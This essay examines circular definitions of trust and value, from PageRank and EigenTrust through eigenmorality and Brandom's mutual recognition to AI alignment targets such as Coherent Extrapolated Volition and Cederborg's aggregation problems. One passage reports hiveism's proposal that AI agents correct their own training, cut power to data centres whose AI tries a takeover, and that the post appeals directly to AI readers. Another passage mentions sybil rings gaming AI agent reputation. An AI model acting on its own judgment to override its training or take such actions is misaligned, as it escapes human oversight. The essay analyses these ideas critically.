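In the version of PageRank that Google used, the chair usually picks a successor as before, but sometimes someone draws the next chair by lot from the whole population. The *damping factor*, *d*, is the fraction of the time that the chair picks, often 0.85. In EigenTrust, the lot can instead favour a short list of computers that the designers already trust. *Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation* (2026) explains that these *pre-trusted peers* help protect the scores against groups of malicious computers that vouch for one another.

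The lot is an anchor, because its probabilities don't depend on anyone's trust. If *p*ⱼ is the chance that the lot falls on person *j*, and *t*ⱼ is *j*'s score, then

*t*ⱼ = (1 − *d*)*p*ⱼ + *d* × (the trust *j* receives, weighted by the scores of those who give it).

These equations have the same form as those for a group choosing dinner, with the lot in place of people's own preferences. If *d* is below 1, they have exactly one solution, and repeated updating converges to it from any starting point.

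To see what this does for two closed groups, add up the scores of all the Greens. Call their total *T* and their combined chance in the lot *P*. All the trust that Greens give stays among Greens, and none comes in from outside, so

*T* = (1 − *d*)*P* + *dT*.

Subtracting *dT* from both sides gives (1 − *d*)*T* = (1 − *d*)*P*, so *T* = *P*. The Greens' total score equals the share the anchor gave them. The damping factor cancels out, so this is true even if we use the lot only once in a thousand turns.

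| Who is in the lot | Greens' total score | Blues' total score |
|---|---|---|
| All ten people, with equal chances | 60% | 40% |
| One Green and one Blue, with equal chances | 50% | 50% |
| Two Blues | 0% | 100% |

The anchor determines the content, as Zaire's and Yancy's fixed opinions did for Xannon. But the anchor alone also determines each group's share, and people's treatment of one another affects only how that share is divided among the group's members. A designer who wanted to learn whether the Greens or the Blues were more trustworthy would only recover the assumption he or she had built into the anchor.

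Trust between the groups weakens this result only a little. With the earlier figures of 1% and 2%, a damping factor of 0.85 and a lot that includes everyone equally, the Greens' total is 61%, close to the 60% they get from the lot. If the lot includes only Blues, the Greens' total is about 10%.

Designers sometimes want to decide between closed groups. *TrustFlow* (2026), which proposes a reputation system for AI agents that people hire to do tasks, lists fake identities and rings of agents that vote for one another among the attacks to expect. Suppose a marketplace has 100 honest agents, and someone adds 1,000 fakes that endorse only one another. If the lot includes everyone equally, the fakes get 91% of the total score, because each new identity receives a share of the anchor. If the lot includes only agents that the designer has checked, the fakes get nothing, provided that no honest agent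 endorses one. The scores then depend on the designer's checks being sound, and an honest newcomer whom nobody has endorsed also gets nothing.

### A majority that shuns a minority

Aaronson himself gives the best-known objection to eigenmorality. Suppose 98% of people are always kind to one another and always cruel to the other 2%, whom they recognise by a trivial feature such as nose length. The 2% are kind to one another and cruel to the majority. Both scores rate the majority as almost perfectly good. Eigenjesus gives the minority almost no credits, and eigenmoses rates them as almost perfectly evil. Aaronson notes that many people have thought about morality this way for much of history, but he expects the result to make modern readers uncomfortable.

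The majority doesn't need to be nearly that large. With 98 people against 2, one round of eigenmoses gives each member of the majority 98 − 2 = 96 credits and each member of the minority −96. With 51 against 49, the credits are 2 and −2, in the same proportion. Reversing all the signs also solves the equations, so the groups' cruelty to each other is equally consistent with the minority being good and the majority evil. The larger group is rated good only because everyone started with positive credits.

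Erwin argued the point further with the example of the German and Soviet invasion of Poland in 1939, where eigenmorality would rank the invaders as more moral. Aaronson replied that no system for aggregating preferences, including democracy, can cope with a society whose values have become so inverted that it considers evil good. The only solution he knows is for the rest of the world to defeat such a society in war.

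He is right about any procedure that has no values of its own. If every voter switches sides on a question, the result of a majority vote switches too, and nothing in the procedure shows that anything went wrong. The reply better fits Aaronson's other proposal in the same post, which is to give more political weight to people whom trusted people trust. Eigenmorality aggregates people's behavior, not their preferences. The 98% also needn't have inverted values. They may sincerely believe in kindness but fail to extend it to people with long noses. The claim that nothing works in Nazi Germany doesn't excuse a method that goes wrong in this much more common case.

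Even if we simply count how often each person cooperates, the majority scores 98% and the minority 2%, so the circular weighting isn't the main cause of the problem. One reader suggested grouping people first and judging how each group treats the others. The two groups would then score equally badly, which is an improvement, but the scores still wouldn't show which group was persecuting the other. Trusting some members of the minority from the start would raise its score, but whoever chose them could as easily choose members of a gang.

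The computer scientist Luca Trevisan explained in the comments why no such adjustment is enough. Members of a crime syndicate are loyal to one another and cruel to everyone else, and everyone else shuns them. A table of who cooperates with whom can look identical for a crime syndicate and an oppressed minority, so any score calculated from the table alone must be the same for both. Trevisan suggested adding information about time, since the oppressed usually want to discuss how a conflict began.

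Aaronson accepted this and proposed a new definition two days after publishing the post: a moral agent *initiates* defection only against agents it has good reason to believe are immoral. He noted that it would need more clauses, for example about when to forgive someone who has reformed. The definition is still circular, but it works better than he claimed. Someone who never starts a conflict satisfies it whatever anybody else is like, so it can judge some people by their conduct alone. If the long-nosed minority only ever retaliated, its members are moral, and the majority is immoral, however large, because it attacked them without good reason. By the same reasoning, the members of a syndicate that preys on peaceful neighbours are immoral.

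The anchor fails if everyone has started a fight. Suppose two clans have each attacked the other, and that what they had reason to believe doesn't matter. If the first clan is moral, the second is immoral for attacking it, which makes the first clan's attacks permissible. The same reasoning applies if the second clan is moral. They can't both be moral, because each attacked the other, and they can't both be immoral, because each would then have attacked only immoral people, which is permissible. The definition therefore allows exactly two answers, each with one clan moral and the other immoral.

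## Hegel and Brandom on norms made by mutual recognition

Aaronson's definition sorts people who are already agents, meaning that they make choices and their conduct can be judged. The German philosophers Johann Gottlieb Fichte and G. W. F. Hegel thought that even being an agent depends on how other people treat us.

Fichte argued in the 1790s that a person becomes aware of themselves as free when someone else calls on them to choose, which he called a *summons*. A parent does this by asking a child a question and waiting for the answer. The parent has to treat the child as able to answer, and the child has to recognize the parent as someone asking a question, not just making noise.

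Hegel put mutual recognition at the centre of his *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), where he wrote that a self-consciousness "exists only as recognized". In his best-known illustration, one person forces another to serve him. The master gets obedience, but he doesn't regard the servant as an equal, so the servant's recognition can't confirm the master's view of himself as a free person.

The American philosopher Robert Brandom develops this into a general theory of norms. Brandom (2019), in *Recollection and Recognition*, separates *normative statuses* from *normative attitudes*. A status is what someone really has the authority or responsibility to do. An attitude is taking oneself or someone else to have a status. Brandom's Hegel holds that attitudes create statuses, provided the attitudes are mutual. On this *mutual recognition account*, people have a status because others with that status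 grant it.

### From commands to mutual recognition

Many early modern writers explained obligation by the command of a superior, which raises the question of what entitles the superior to command. Brandom (2015), in *From Subordination, through Autonomy, to Mutual Recognition*, collects their answers. Hobbes thought God's irresistible power was enough. Locke thought God was entitled to command us because he made us. Pufendorf thought power alone couldn't oblige anyone, and that the superior must also have done us some extraordinary good or have our consent.

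In 1706 Leibniz pointed out a circle. If a superior must be entitled to command, and only a superior's command can create an entitlement, then the first superior needs another superior to entitle him. Hobbes avoids the circle by basing the entitlement on power, which is a plain fact, but this would also entitle a robber to command his victims.

For Kant, each person has the authority to bind themselves, so I am responsible for something because I take myself to be. But if I also decide what my commitment requires, I haven't bound myself to anything. I could promise to drive you to the airport, then decide in the morning that sending you the bus timetable counts as driving you.

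Brandom (1999), in *Some Pragmatist Themes in Hegel's Idealism*, finds the solution in a division of labour. Only I can make the promise, but other people decide what it commits me to, so I can't get out of it by redefining "drive".

Kant still left one status that nobody's attitudes create, the dignity of rational beings. Every rational being has the authority to bind itself, and everyone else has a duty to respect that authority. On Brandom's reading, Hegel drops this exception. I have the authority to make commitments only if others attribute it to me, and their attribution counts only if I attribute the same authority to them.

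### Good players in each other's eyes

Brandom illustrates the structure with chess. I can choose to count anyone who manages a legal game as a good player, or only grandmasters, but I can't choose whether those people count me as good. The lower I set my standard, the easier it is to earn recognition from the people who meet it.

Suppose Dora belongs to a chess club with Emil, a beginner, and Faye, a grandmaster. Dora considers both of them good players, but only Emil considers her one. Dora is then a good player in the group she forms with Emil, but not in the group she would like to form with Faye. If she raises her standard and stops counting Emil, nobody she still considers good considers her good.

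This is not yet circular, because nobody needs to be a good player before listing the people they count as good. If each member wrote such a list, anyone could find the pairs who named each other. Gauthier's definition of a cooperator could fit several different groups even when everyone's conduct was known, but here the lists determine a single set of pairs.

Real chess players can judge each other by their games. If "good player" meant only "someone on a mutual list", Dora would have no reason to list Emil except that he might list her, and Emil would be in the same position. It would be possible for both of them to list each other, or for neither to do so.

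### Who grants the first status?

If everyone becomes a free agent through somebody else's summons, someone must have summoned the first people. Fichte concluded that a spirit must have taken charge of them, much as the book of Genesis describes. This ends the regress with a being that needed no summons.

Brandom answers that two people gain authority at the same time by recognising each other, so neither needs to have it first in order to grant it. He says people can't give themselves authority on their own. Similarly, when two people found a firm, they become partners together, and neither has to be one first.

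This works only if the attitudes come before the status. Suppose Emil and Dora could each get authority only from the other, and each one's recognition counted only if that person already had authority. It would then be consistent to say that both have authority or that neither does, just as "This sentence is true" can consistently be called true or false. Brandom avoids this by making the mutual attitudes sufficient for the status.

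So the question about the first status becomes a question about the first attitude. Founding partners know what a partner is from contract law and other firms. The first two people to recognise each other would have had to treat one another as having authority when nobody had ever had any, and it is unclear what that would have involved.

### Two ways to describe an attitude

Kiesselbach (2012) presents the standard objection as a dilemma in *Constructing Commitment. Brandom's Pragmatist Take on Rule-Following*. A theorist has to describe people's attitudes either with normative words, such as "correct" and "entitled", or without them.

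If we avoid normative words and describe only what people do and how others respond, our description will fit many different rules. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004 and 1008. His work up to 1000 fits the rule "add 2", but it also fits "add 2 up to 1000 and then add 4" and infinitely many other rules. If his teacher has never taken a class beyond 1000, her past corrections fit all of these rules too. Writing the rule down doesn't help, because someone could misread it, and a second rule for reading the first would need a third.

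Rewards and punishments don't help much either. Lauer (2009), in *Genuine Normativity, Expressive Bootstrapping, and Normative Phenomenalism*, describes a thought experiment by the philosopher John Haugeland about hominids without language. They tend to imitate one another, encourage imitation and suppress anything unusual. Over time they settle into shared habits, which we could call norms, and these habits shape how they treat the next newcomer.

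But the hominids can't all be wrong about their norms, since a norm is whatever they jointly enforce. This account may work for greetings and folk dances, but not for a claim that a coin is copper, which can be false even if everyone accepts it. Lauer doubts that the account distinguishes people who give reasons from hens that maintain a pecking order.

An account that allows normative words could instead say that people have a status when others *properly* take them to have it. Kiesselbach quotes the philosopher Gideon Rosen, who compares this to saying that a painting is an authentic Vermeer if and only if someone correctly attributes it to Vermeer. That is true, but it doesn't explain what makes a Vermeer authentic.

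Brandom accepts the second description. He sees no reason to use only non-normative words, because using a word correctly is also something people do. That is true, and a theorist may mention it. But the theory then describes how people who already have norms make more of them, without explaining how attitudes produce norms in the first place.

In the first half of the dilemma, the attitudes leave the content open because too many norms fit them. The content may be definite in the second half, but the explanation is circular.

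### Putting the theorist in the market

Kiesselbach defends the second option with the example of a dollar note. Like the shopkeeper's banknote, it has value because enough people will exchange goods for it, which gives each of them good reason to do the same. Anyone who then treats it as worthless makes a mistake. In a shorter paper, *From Practical Attitude to Normative Status*, he adds that this is a mistake even if nobody notices. He grants that there is a circle, but says it is in the market, not in the explanation of the market.

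He then argues that the theorist is part of the market too. If an economist announces that a note is worth one loaf of bread while everyone else trades it for two, people will rush to buy her notes for a loaf each. She can't refuse by saying she was only describing the currency, because if she meant what she said, she should welcome the deals. The price may move towards one loaf if the market is small, but in a large market she will go broke.

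Kiesselbach treats statements about meaning the same way. A customer orders water, and the waiter brings tea and insists that it is water. The customer can reply that in restaurants "water" means clear H₂O. If the waiter accepts this, that is what the word means, at least between the two of them. The customer could also give in and order "cold bottled H₂O" from then on. Giving in is worse when there are more speakers, because it splits the language in two. Either way, people use talk about meaning to align their habits.

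Money makes this persuasive partly because we can describe what people do with it in plain terms. But described that way, the economist's error is a wrong guess about what other people will pay, which doesn't break a rule. The traders also couldn't all be wrong about what a note buys. When people say that a whole market has overpriced houses, they usually mean that prices are out of line with rents or wages, which is a standard independent of what buyers will currently pay.

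Kiesselbach does consider whether a whole community can go wrong. In his example, everyone wakes up one day and starts calling tea "water" in restaurants. He thinks we may say that they are all misusing their own word, because we can imagine ourselves as members who kept to the old use. He adds that another theorist could say the word has changed its meaning, and that arguing is pointless unless the two theorists can agree on some inconsistency in the new usage. But, as in the pupil's case, two rules fit the community's behaviour equally well.

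Kiesselbach acknowledges that his defence changes the aim of Brandom's account. He ends by calling the original question a bad one and, instead of explaining how norms arise, describes what people do when they talk about norms. This answers the charge of circularity, because he no longer offers the explanation that was supposed to be circular. But it won't satisfy someone who wanted to know how mutual recognition could create authority where there was none.

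### Swimmers and a diving platform

Lauer also thinks the theorist has to take part in the practice, but he expects an outside description to explain more. On his reading, Brandom attempts *expressive bootstrapping*, which means using a simpler vocabulary to describe what people must do to count as using a richer one, without translating the richer one. By analogy, someone can explain what counts as a serve or a set in tennis without playing. Similarly, someone might explain what counts as making a claim without being able to say what anyone has claimed.

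In Brandom's theory, speakers keep score of one another's commitments. Suppose Emil says that a coin is copper but believes that copper doesn't conduct electricity. Faye, who knows that it does, has to keep two entries for him. One records that Emil accepts that the coin won't conduct, which helps her predict what he will do. The other records that by calling the coin copper, he has committed himself to the claim that it will conduct.

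Everyone who keeps score this way distinguishes what people think they are committed to from what they are really committed to. Scorekeepers can apply this distinction, which Haugeland's hominids did not need, to themselves and to the whole group.

Several critics reply that this gives only the appearance of objective norms. A visitor watching from a distance would see only that Emil has one set of attitudes and Faye another. John McDowell objected that people could have this whole structure and still be playing an elaborate game whose moves weren't about anything.

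Lauer answers that nobody can see from a distance what the visitor is asking for. To find out what Emil has committed himself to, the visitor has to start keeping score herself, using her own beliefs about copper. Lauer compares her to someone on a diving platform above a pool, who can see patterns in how people swim but has to jump in to swim with them.

Peter Grönert thinks this is circular, because a visitor who joins in must already understand the difference between what is correct and what she happens to think. Lauer replies that the visitor can later step back out, observe herself, and see that her own appeals to what is correct also consist in applying attitudes she happens to have, although she can't take the view from inside and the view from outside at the same time.

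He seems right about understanding other people, since nobody could work out what Emil's claim commits him to without some beliefs about copper. But the visitor already has those beliefs, and standards for using them, when she arrives, so her arrival can't explain how a community acquired its first norms.

A visitor's conclusions also depend on her own beliefs. Two visitors who disagree about whether copper conducts electricity will attribute different commitments to Emil. Brandom accepts this, and holds that speakers share the distinction between being right and seeming right but need not agree on what is right. The visitors can test a coin with a battery and a bulb, but it is much less clear how they could test whether Emil has authority over Faye.

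### Judges past and future

Brandom's historical model might supply what the present members of a community can't. He imagines an idealised common law with no founding statute, only a long series of decided cases. A judge can justify a ruling only by citing earlier ones, but she also decides which of them count as precedents and may set some aside as mistakes.

Brandom himself raises the objection that if today's judge can choose which cases to follow and how to read them, earlier judges have no real authority over her. He replies that later judges will hold her to account. If they decide that she misread the cases she inherited, her ruling will have no authority. They will answer to their own successors in the same way, and there is no last judge whose reading settles the matter.

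Suppose two courts have held keepers liable, without proof of carelessness, for a tiger and a bear that escaped. The next case concerns a farmer's bull. The earlier rulings fit both a rule about wild animals, which would not make the farmer liable, and a rule about large animals, which would. The judge chooses the first rule. Her successor may agree with her, or may hold that the earlier cases were about size. Each new ruling excludes some rules, but many others still fit, just as many rules fitted the pupil's numbers.

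An endless line of judges also makes it harder to say that any ruling is settled. Suppose, to simplify, that a ruling is correct exactly when the next judge correctly upholds it, and that every judge upholds the previous ruling. These assumptions are equally consistent with all the rulings being correct and with all of them being incorrect. In this simple version, only a final judge whose rulings were automatically correct could decide between these possibilities and so settle the norm's content. But nobody would hold her responsible for her choice, so Brandom gives up the final judge to keep everyone answerable.

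Brandom's full version also gives past cases some authority, which would help if it were clear what they required. On his account, a judge reconstructs the past so that her rule appears to be the one the good decisions were following. A judge who preferred the rule about large animals could give an equally coherent reconstruction. Houlgate, in a review of *A Spirit of Trust*, Brandom's 2019 book on Hegel, notes that for Brandom such reconstruction is how people come to regard a norm as objective, and that it gives them no direct access to the truth.

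Kiesselbach remarks in a note that if Brandom's original account is viciously circular, the historical version must be too. That seems correct, since earlier and later judges have the same kind of authority as the present one, and the theory has to explain the authority of them all.

Unlike judges in the idealised model, real judges owe their position to an appointment, which doesn't depend on whether later judges like their rulings. They also know that tigers maul people. Brandom leaves room for facts like this, since the judge receives the facts of the case in non-legal words. He also holds more generally that the things people perceive have some authority over how they apply concepts. These inputs can anchor a concept such as "copper" or "dangerous animal", but the idealised model has nothing comparable to anchor the authority of the judges themselves.

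### Conferring a status or responding to one

All these replies are defenses of the view that recognition *confers* a status. On a rival view, recognition *responds* to something already there, so it can be mistaken. Socrates gave Euthyphro the same choice about piety and the gods' approval.

Governments create some statuses and recognise others that already exist. They make someone a citizen by naturalising them. But under international law, a person who meets the definition of a refugee is one before any government says so, and a government that denies it is mistaken.

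Houlgate argues that Hegel himself derives the concept of right from the nature of free will, so a right ought to be recognized even before anyone recognizes it. Courts and laws make the right effective but don't create it. Houlgate thinks Brandom's theory can't accommodate a norm of this kind, which people neither make nor simply find in nature.

The philosophers Axel Honneth and Arto Laitinen have defended response accounts in their own right, holding that in recognising people we respond to valuable features they already have. Recognition still matters on this view. A child whom everyone ignores may never learn to trust her own judgment, so she may need recognition to develop or use the capacities that make her worth recognising. Fichte's summons could work the same way, since a parent's question may awaken a child's freedom without granting her the status of a free being.

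The difference matters most for people whom nobody recognises, such as the servant in Hegel's example of the master and servant. Brandom's account explains why the master fails to get the authority he claims: the only person who recognises him is one he refuses to recognise. But the servant fails to get authority for a similar reason. If authority requires mutual recognition, the master can't be ignoring authority that the servant already has. Brandom can say that both men misunderstand authority and would do better to recognise each other. That gives them a reason to change, but the servant also seems to have a complaint of his own, which a response account can identify.

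Response accounts avoid the circle because they deny that recognition alone creates the status. People recognize each other in response to a feature they already have, so Dora and Emil can look for it in each other before either has granted recognition. Defenders then have to say which feature it is and why it calls for recognition.

Honneth's answer brings back some of the difficulty. He thinks the qualities people can recognise in one another have changed over history, as societies have come to value new things about a person. If a quality deserves recognition only because a society has learned to value it, we can ask whether the society was responding to value the quality already had or conferring value on it.

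## Consensus and extrapolated agreement as an AI's target

Some proposals for AI give a system the sole goal of finding and carrying out whatever the agents it affects would agree on. The hope is that agreement will do something similar to mutual recognition, which was supposed to give people an authority that none of them had alone.

In *Recursive Alignment*, the pseudonymous blogger hiveism argues that AI should resolve conflicts between goals instead of serving one side. Even if engineers learned to make AI do exactly what its owners want, two powerful owners could still use their systems to fight each other for control of the world. An *aligned agent* has no agenda of its own and resolves conflicts by seeking *consensus*, the agreement that everyone affected would reach with enough information and time to deliberate. The proposal is recursive because an aligned agent also tries to get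 better at seeking consensus and corrects anything in its own training that gets in the way.

Aligned agents would form a network in which they test one another, share information with peers they trust, and cut the power to any data centre whose AI tried to take over the world. Once such agents hold most of the world's power, hiveism argues, even a selfish agent will do best by joining them, so the network will sustain itself. Reaching that point is harder, because the proposed way to make an aligned AI is to mix it with AIs that are already aligned, much as sourdough is made from an existing starter. hiveism also appeals directly to any AI system that reads the post, hoping the argument will start the process.

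### A network with nothing to settle

Suppose three AI systems control a reservoir above an empty valley, and each wants only to resolve conflicts between goals. None of them cares how much water they release, so they have no conflict to resolve, and all release schedules are equally good to them. They are in the same position as a group in which everyone defers. Their network might still be very stable, but stability means only that they will keep cooperating, and doesn't determine what they will do. hiveism accepts part of this and describes consensus as "empty of any goal".

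Now a farm opens in the valley and wants 80% of the water in summer. The three systems have a target that nobody opposes, so the farm gets its 80%. Then a town grows up downstream and wants to keep 80% for the winter. The two could end the conflict by taking half each, by giving the farm more in return for a payment, or by agreeing on a rule that changes in dry years. hiveism's definition selects the agreement they would reach with enough information and time, which assumes there is exactly one.

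Driving the farmers out would end the conflict too. hiveism can rule this out because the farmers would never agree to it, but that relies on the farmers' attachment to their land. A wish to resolve conflicts would not rule it out on its own. The proposal therefore needs members or neighbours with aims of their own. hiveism wants as many different goals as possible to flourish, but also expects a wise agent to see through goals and let them go. If the farmers and the townspeople did that, the three systems would again have nothing to settle.

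hiveism also expects an aligned AI to choose the path of least suffering, and would have developers sign a commitment that includes not destroying the world. Both ideas are sensible, but neither follows from the definition of an aligned agent.

### Fred and the two boxes

Asking what people would agree on if they had more information and time is a form of *idealisation*, which replaces people's actual reactions with those they would have under better conditions. The best-known proposal of this kind in AI alignment is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004).

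A man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that in one sense Fred wants box B, and calls this his *volition*. To work it out, an AI needs a procedure that starts with facts about Fred's mind and about the world, and ends with what Fred would choose. Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should begin by doing this for all of humanity. He defined the result as our wish under a series of conditions:

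- *If we knew more.* Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was.
- *Thought faster.* Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate arrangement of ropes and sticks might find a simpler way after another week's thought, and prefer it.
- *Were more the people we wished we were.* Fred has decided to kill Steve, supposedly to protect others. In fact he hates Steve, but he also hopes to become someone who hates nobody. That better Fred would be horrified, so the murder isn't part of Fred's volition.
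- *Had grown up farther together.* The procedure predicts how people would develop through contact with one another, not how each would develop alone in a padded cell.
- *Where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges.* If the outcome depends on decisions that people haven't made and nobody can predict, the AI leaves the options open.
- *Where our wishes cohere rather than interfere.* The AI acts on wishes that many people hold strongly and few strongly oppose. This isn't a head count, since a clear, strong preference held by 10% of people might cancel a weak, confused one held by 60%.
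- *Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated.* The procedure counts only those of Fred's desires that he would want it to count.
- *Interpreted as we wish that interpreted.* The procedure can rewrite or replace itself.

In *Collective Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) says that the AI defines itself as an approximation to this collective wish. The extrapolated wish is therefore the value target, and the data are facts about people's minds. Yudkowsky was correcting a reader on a mailing list who took the wish itself to be data that the AI would use to find out what people want.

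### Which circles idealisation removes

The procedure starts with real people, who already want diamonds and bananas. These wants are anchors, because people have them whatever anyone thinks of the AI's eventual plan. The plan also doesn't become good because people can be talked into approving it. (An AI that changed people before reading their minds could still change the result.)

Idealisation can't supply wants that nobody has, so it doesn't help two people who each want only what the other wants. It also doesn't make every wish consistent. Yudkowsky imagines someone who wouldn't want a banana if he got one, but would indignantly demand one if he didn't. He calls this *muddle*, and proposes that the AI give muddled wishes less weight.

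Defining a target by what people would want if they grew up together is not circular, even though what Fred comes to want depends on Steve and what Steve comes to want depends on Fred. The sequence starts with the views they hold now, and each person's views next year depend on the other's views this year. The difficulty is that the result can depend on who talks to whom.

Suppose Fred wants to drain a marsh, Ines wants to keep it, and Omar has no opinion. Omar will adopt the view of whoever talks to him first, and whoever is then outnumbered will give in. All three will end up wanting to drain the marsh if Fred reaches Omar first, or to keep it if Ines does. They agree completely in both cases, so their agreement doesn't show that they wanted either outcome all along.

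Yudkowsky has a partial answer. If nobody can predict who will reach Omar first, the result has a high *spread*, his term for unpredictability, and the AI should wait for people to decide. But if Omar lives next door to Fred, the AI can confidently predict that everyone will want to drain the marsh, even though this depends on Omar's address. Yudkowsky also suggests that the procedure might leave out some social influences, such as the most appealing trash television, but it would then need a way to tell good influences from bad ones.

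### Who chooses the procedure?

Yudkowsky states that someone has to define the procedure, and that calling a procedure an extrapolation doesn't make it one. For example, he could give that name to a program that simulated replacing Fred with a potted plant and inferred Fred's wishes from the waving of its leaves.

The last two conditions are meant to let people correct a bad choice, but the AI needs a procedure to find out how they would correct it. Suppose one procedure predicts what Fred would want after ten years of reading alone, and another predicts what he would want after ten years of arguing with his neighbours. In each case, the predicted Fred may come to trust the way he spent those years and endorse the procedure that assumed it. Both procedures would then extrapolate Fred as he wishes, each according to its own prediction of his wishes, so the result depends on which one the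 programmers chose first.

*Full-Stack Alignment* raises a similar objection to every attempt to correct preferences by imagining what people would want if they were better informed. Preferences alone don't determine what counts as "full information" or which choices to discard as products of addiction, so deciding these things requires a view about what is good for people.

Someone also has to decide how far to extrapolate people's wishes. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI and would need years of education before he could say how to program one. Yudkowsky asks whether today's Fred would recognise the person he would become. His solution is to give our distant selves more power to forbid than to command. If they would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, the AI shouldn't make us fill our lives with it, but probably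 should stop us from destroying the cheesecake we have. When people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should call a programmer or shut down safely. These rules limit the damage a badly chosen procedure can do, but the programmers still have to choose the procedure and decide how much chaos is too much.

### What 51% could do to the other 49%

Even if an AI could perfectly predict every person's considered wishes, it would still need a rule for combining them. Thomas Cederborg examines several such rules in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025). One is the *Condorcet criterion* from voting theory, which requires choosing any option that would beat every other in a one-on-one vote.

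Suppose 51% of people agree about everything, and all of them would slightly prefer that the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible. That option beats every other by 51 to 49, so an AI that follows the criterion has to choose it, however strongly the minority objects. Cederborg points out that the criterion is much safer in ordinary politics, where a majority that barely cares won't risk a civil war. A sufficiently powerful AI could carry out the persecution without the majority having to risk or give up anything.

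Majorities that agree about everything are rare, and people outvoted on one question are usually in the majority on another. This may make the danger remote, but Cederborg notes that such blocs matter more if many people value having the same values as the majority.

Suppose that in a population of 100, 26 people agree about everything and want the AI to hurt 49 others, who oppose it. The remaining 25 have no views of their own and simply want to share the majority's values. If those 25 abstained, the proposal would lose by 49 to 26. If they side with the 26, it wins by 51 to 49, and if they side with the 49, it loses by 74 to 26. Both of these results are fixed points, because the 25 share the majority's values either way. People who want to agree with the majority can therefore enable about a quarter of the population to win every vote, and nothing in anyone's own preferences determines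 whether this happens.

Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal largely avoids this objection, because strong opposition from 49% of people would outweigh a mild wish among the rest. A later version, in which delegates for each person negotiate, is more vulnerable. The delegates know that if they fail to agree, a random draw will decide whose wishes the AI carries out. Without an agreement, a bare majority would have a 49% chance of losing everything, so it would compromise.

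But this rule rewards people who want to hurt others, as Cederborg, in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, pointed out. Yudkowsky accepted the objection and illustrated it with numbers. Let a wonderful future be worth 1 to most people, nothing at all be worth 0, and hell be worth −100. If 1% of people sincerely want to put everyone else through hell, the draw is worth

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

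to the rest. Since this is less than 0, they would do better to give the 1% the entire future in return for being left unharmed. One reader doubted that anybody would still want such things after proper reflection. Cederborg replied that, whoever takes part, the rule gives the most power to those most determined to hurt others.

Another repair is to allow only changes that make nobody worse off. This leaves the AI with no options, because among billions of people every action, including doing nothing, makes someone worse off. A different repair is to put people's scores on a common scale and add them up, but this can let a fanatic decide the outcome. Cederborg considers a scale that gives everyone's scores the same variance, a measure of how spread out they are. Suppose there are a million possible outcomes. An ordinary person likes half of them and dislikes the other half, while Bob, the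 fanatic, wants exactly one and considers the rest equally worthless. On the common scale, the gap between good and bad is 2 points for the ordinary person and about 1,000 for Bob, so he can outvote nearly 500 people. With enough possible outcomes, he can outvote everyone on Earth.

Cederborg concludes from these cases that a group wants something only relative to a rule for settling its disagreements, and that people also disagree about the rule. He proposes a condition that he calls necessary but far from sufficient: everyone should have meaningful influence over which preferences *about them* the AI adopts. Steve would then have a say in whether the AI adopted other people's wish to see him suffer. This condition would rule out the worst cases above, but it is hard to say which preferences are about Steve, since a plan to dam the river above his house could affect him without mentioning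 him.

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, proposes a target for answers to political questions. People on each side of an issue would be asked whether an answer fairly represents their view, and the best answer would be the one whose lowest approval rate from any side is highest. An answer that 60% of each side approves would beat one approved by 90% of one side and 20% of the other. The size of each side doesn't matter, so a majority can't ignore a minority. But somebody has to decide what the sides are, and a side that approved of nothing would give every answer a score of zero.

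### Asking which value is wiser

All these rules use either people's current wishes or a prediction of how those wishes would change. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, instead ask people to compare the values behind their wishes. They define a value as a criterion that someone uses to make choices and that isn't merely a means to something else. If you want a restaurant where you can reconnect with an old friend, it has to be open, but only your wish for a place that allows intimacy counts as a value.

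They tested the method on a representative sample of 500 Americans, using three deliberately divisive questions. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks a chatbot what to do. Another chatbot interviewed each participant about how the first should answer, to find the values behind slogans such as "pro-life" and "pro-choice". One participant valued helping the girl find people with more life experience who could give her perspective. Another valued encouraging her to make her own choice without imposing any other agenda.

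The participants then compared pairs of values and judged which was wiser to follow in that situation. Each judgment added an arrow from one value to a wiser one, forming a *moral graph*. According to *Full-Stack Alignment*, algorithms can then analyse the graph to identify the group's wisest values.

The algorithm used to rank values can change which one comes first. Suppose participants judge "listen carefully" wiser than each of three other values, and "help her find a mentor" wiser than "listen carefully". Each judgment is drawn as an arrow pointing to the wiser value. Counting arrows puts "listen carefully" first, by three to one. A method like PageRank, which gives more weight to arrows from highly ranked values, puts "help her find a mentor" first because its one arrow comes from "listen carefully".

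Klingefjord and colleagues report that 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process, and that 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value didn't come out on top. They also found that "expert" values, such as those of women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked at the top, although nobody had defined who the experts were.

These findings support different claims about the graph. Participants' approval matters if their judgments are like votes. The success of women with relevant experience matters if the judgments are evidence of which values are wiser, but only if experience makes people wiser about this question. The approval figures can't show that the graph is wise, and they can show that it is fair only if fairness is whatever participants think is fair.

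However, the method isn't circular, because participants judge which value is wiser, not which one others will choose, so their judgments can serve as anchors. Those judgments may still partly reflect the interview. *Full-Stack Alignment* warns that when people settle on a statement of their values in a long conversation with an AI, it becomes hard to tell their own views from suggestions they accepted. That warning is about other methods, but it also seems to apply to a chatbot that interviews people about abortion.

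The interview also filters out some of what people wanted to say. Some participants began with an answer like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" and ended with values such as helping the girl connect her choice to her faith. Klingefjord and colleagues see this as uncovering what mattered to the participants. But the new answer no longer ranks the girl's options, so a participant who believes abortion is forbidden could reasonably feel that the most important part was lost.

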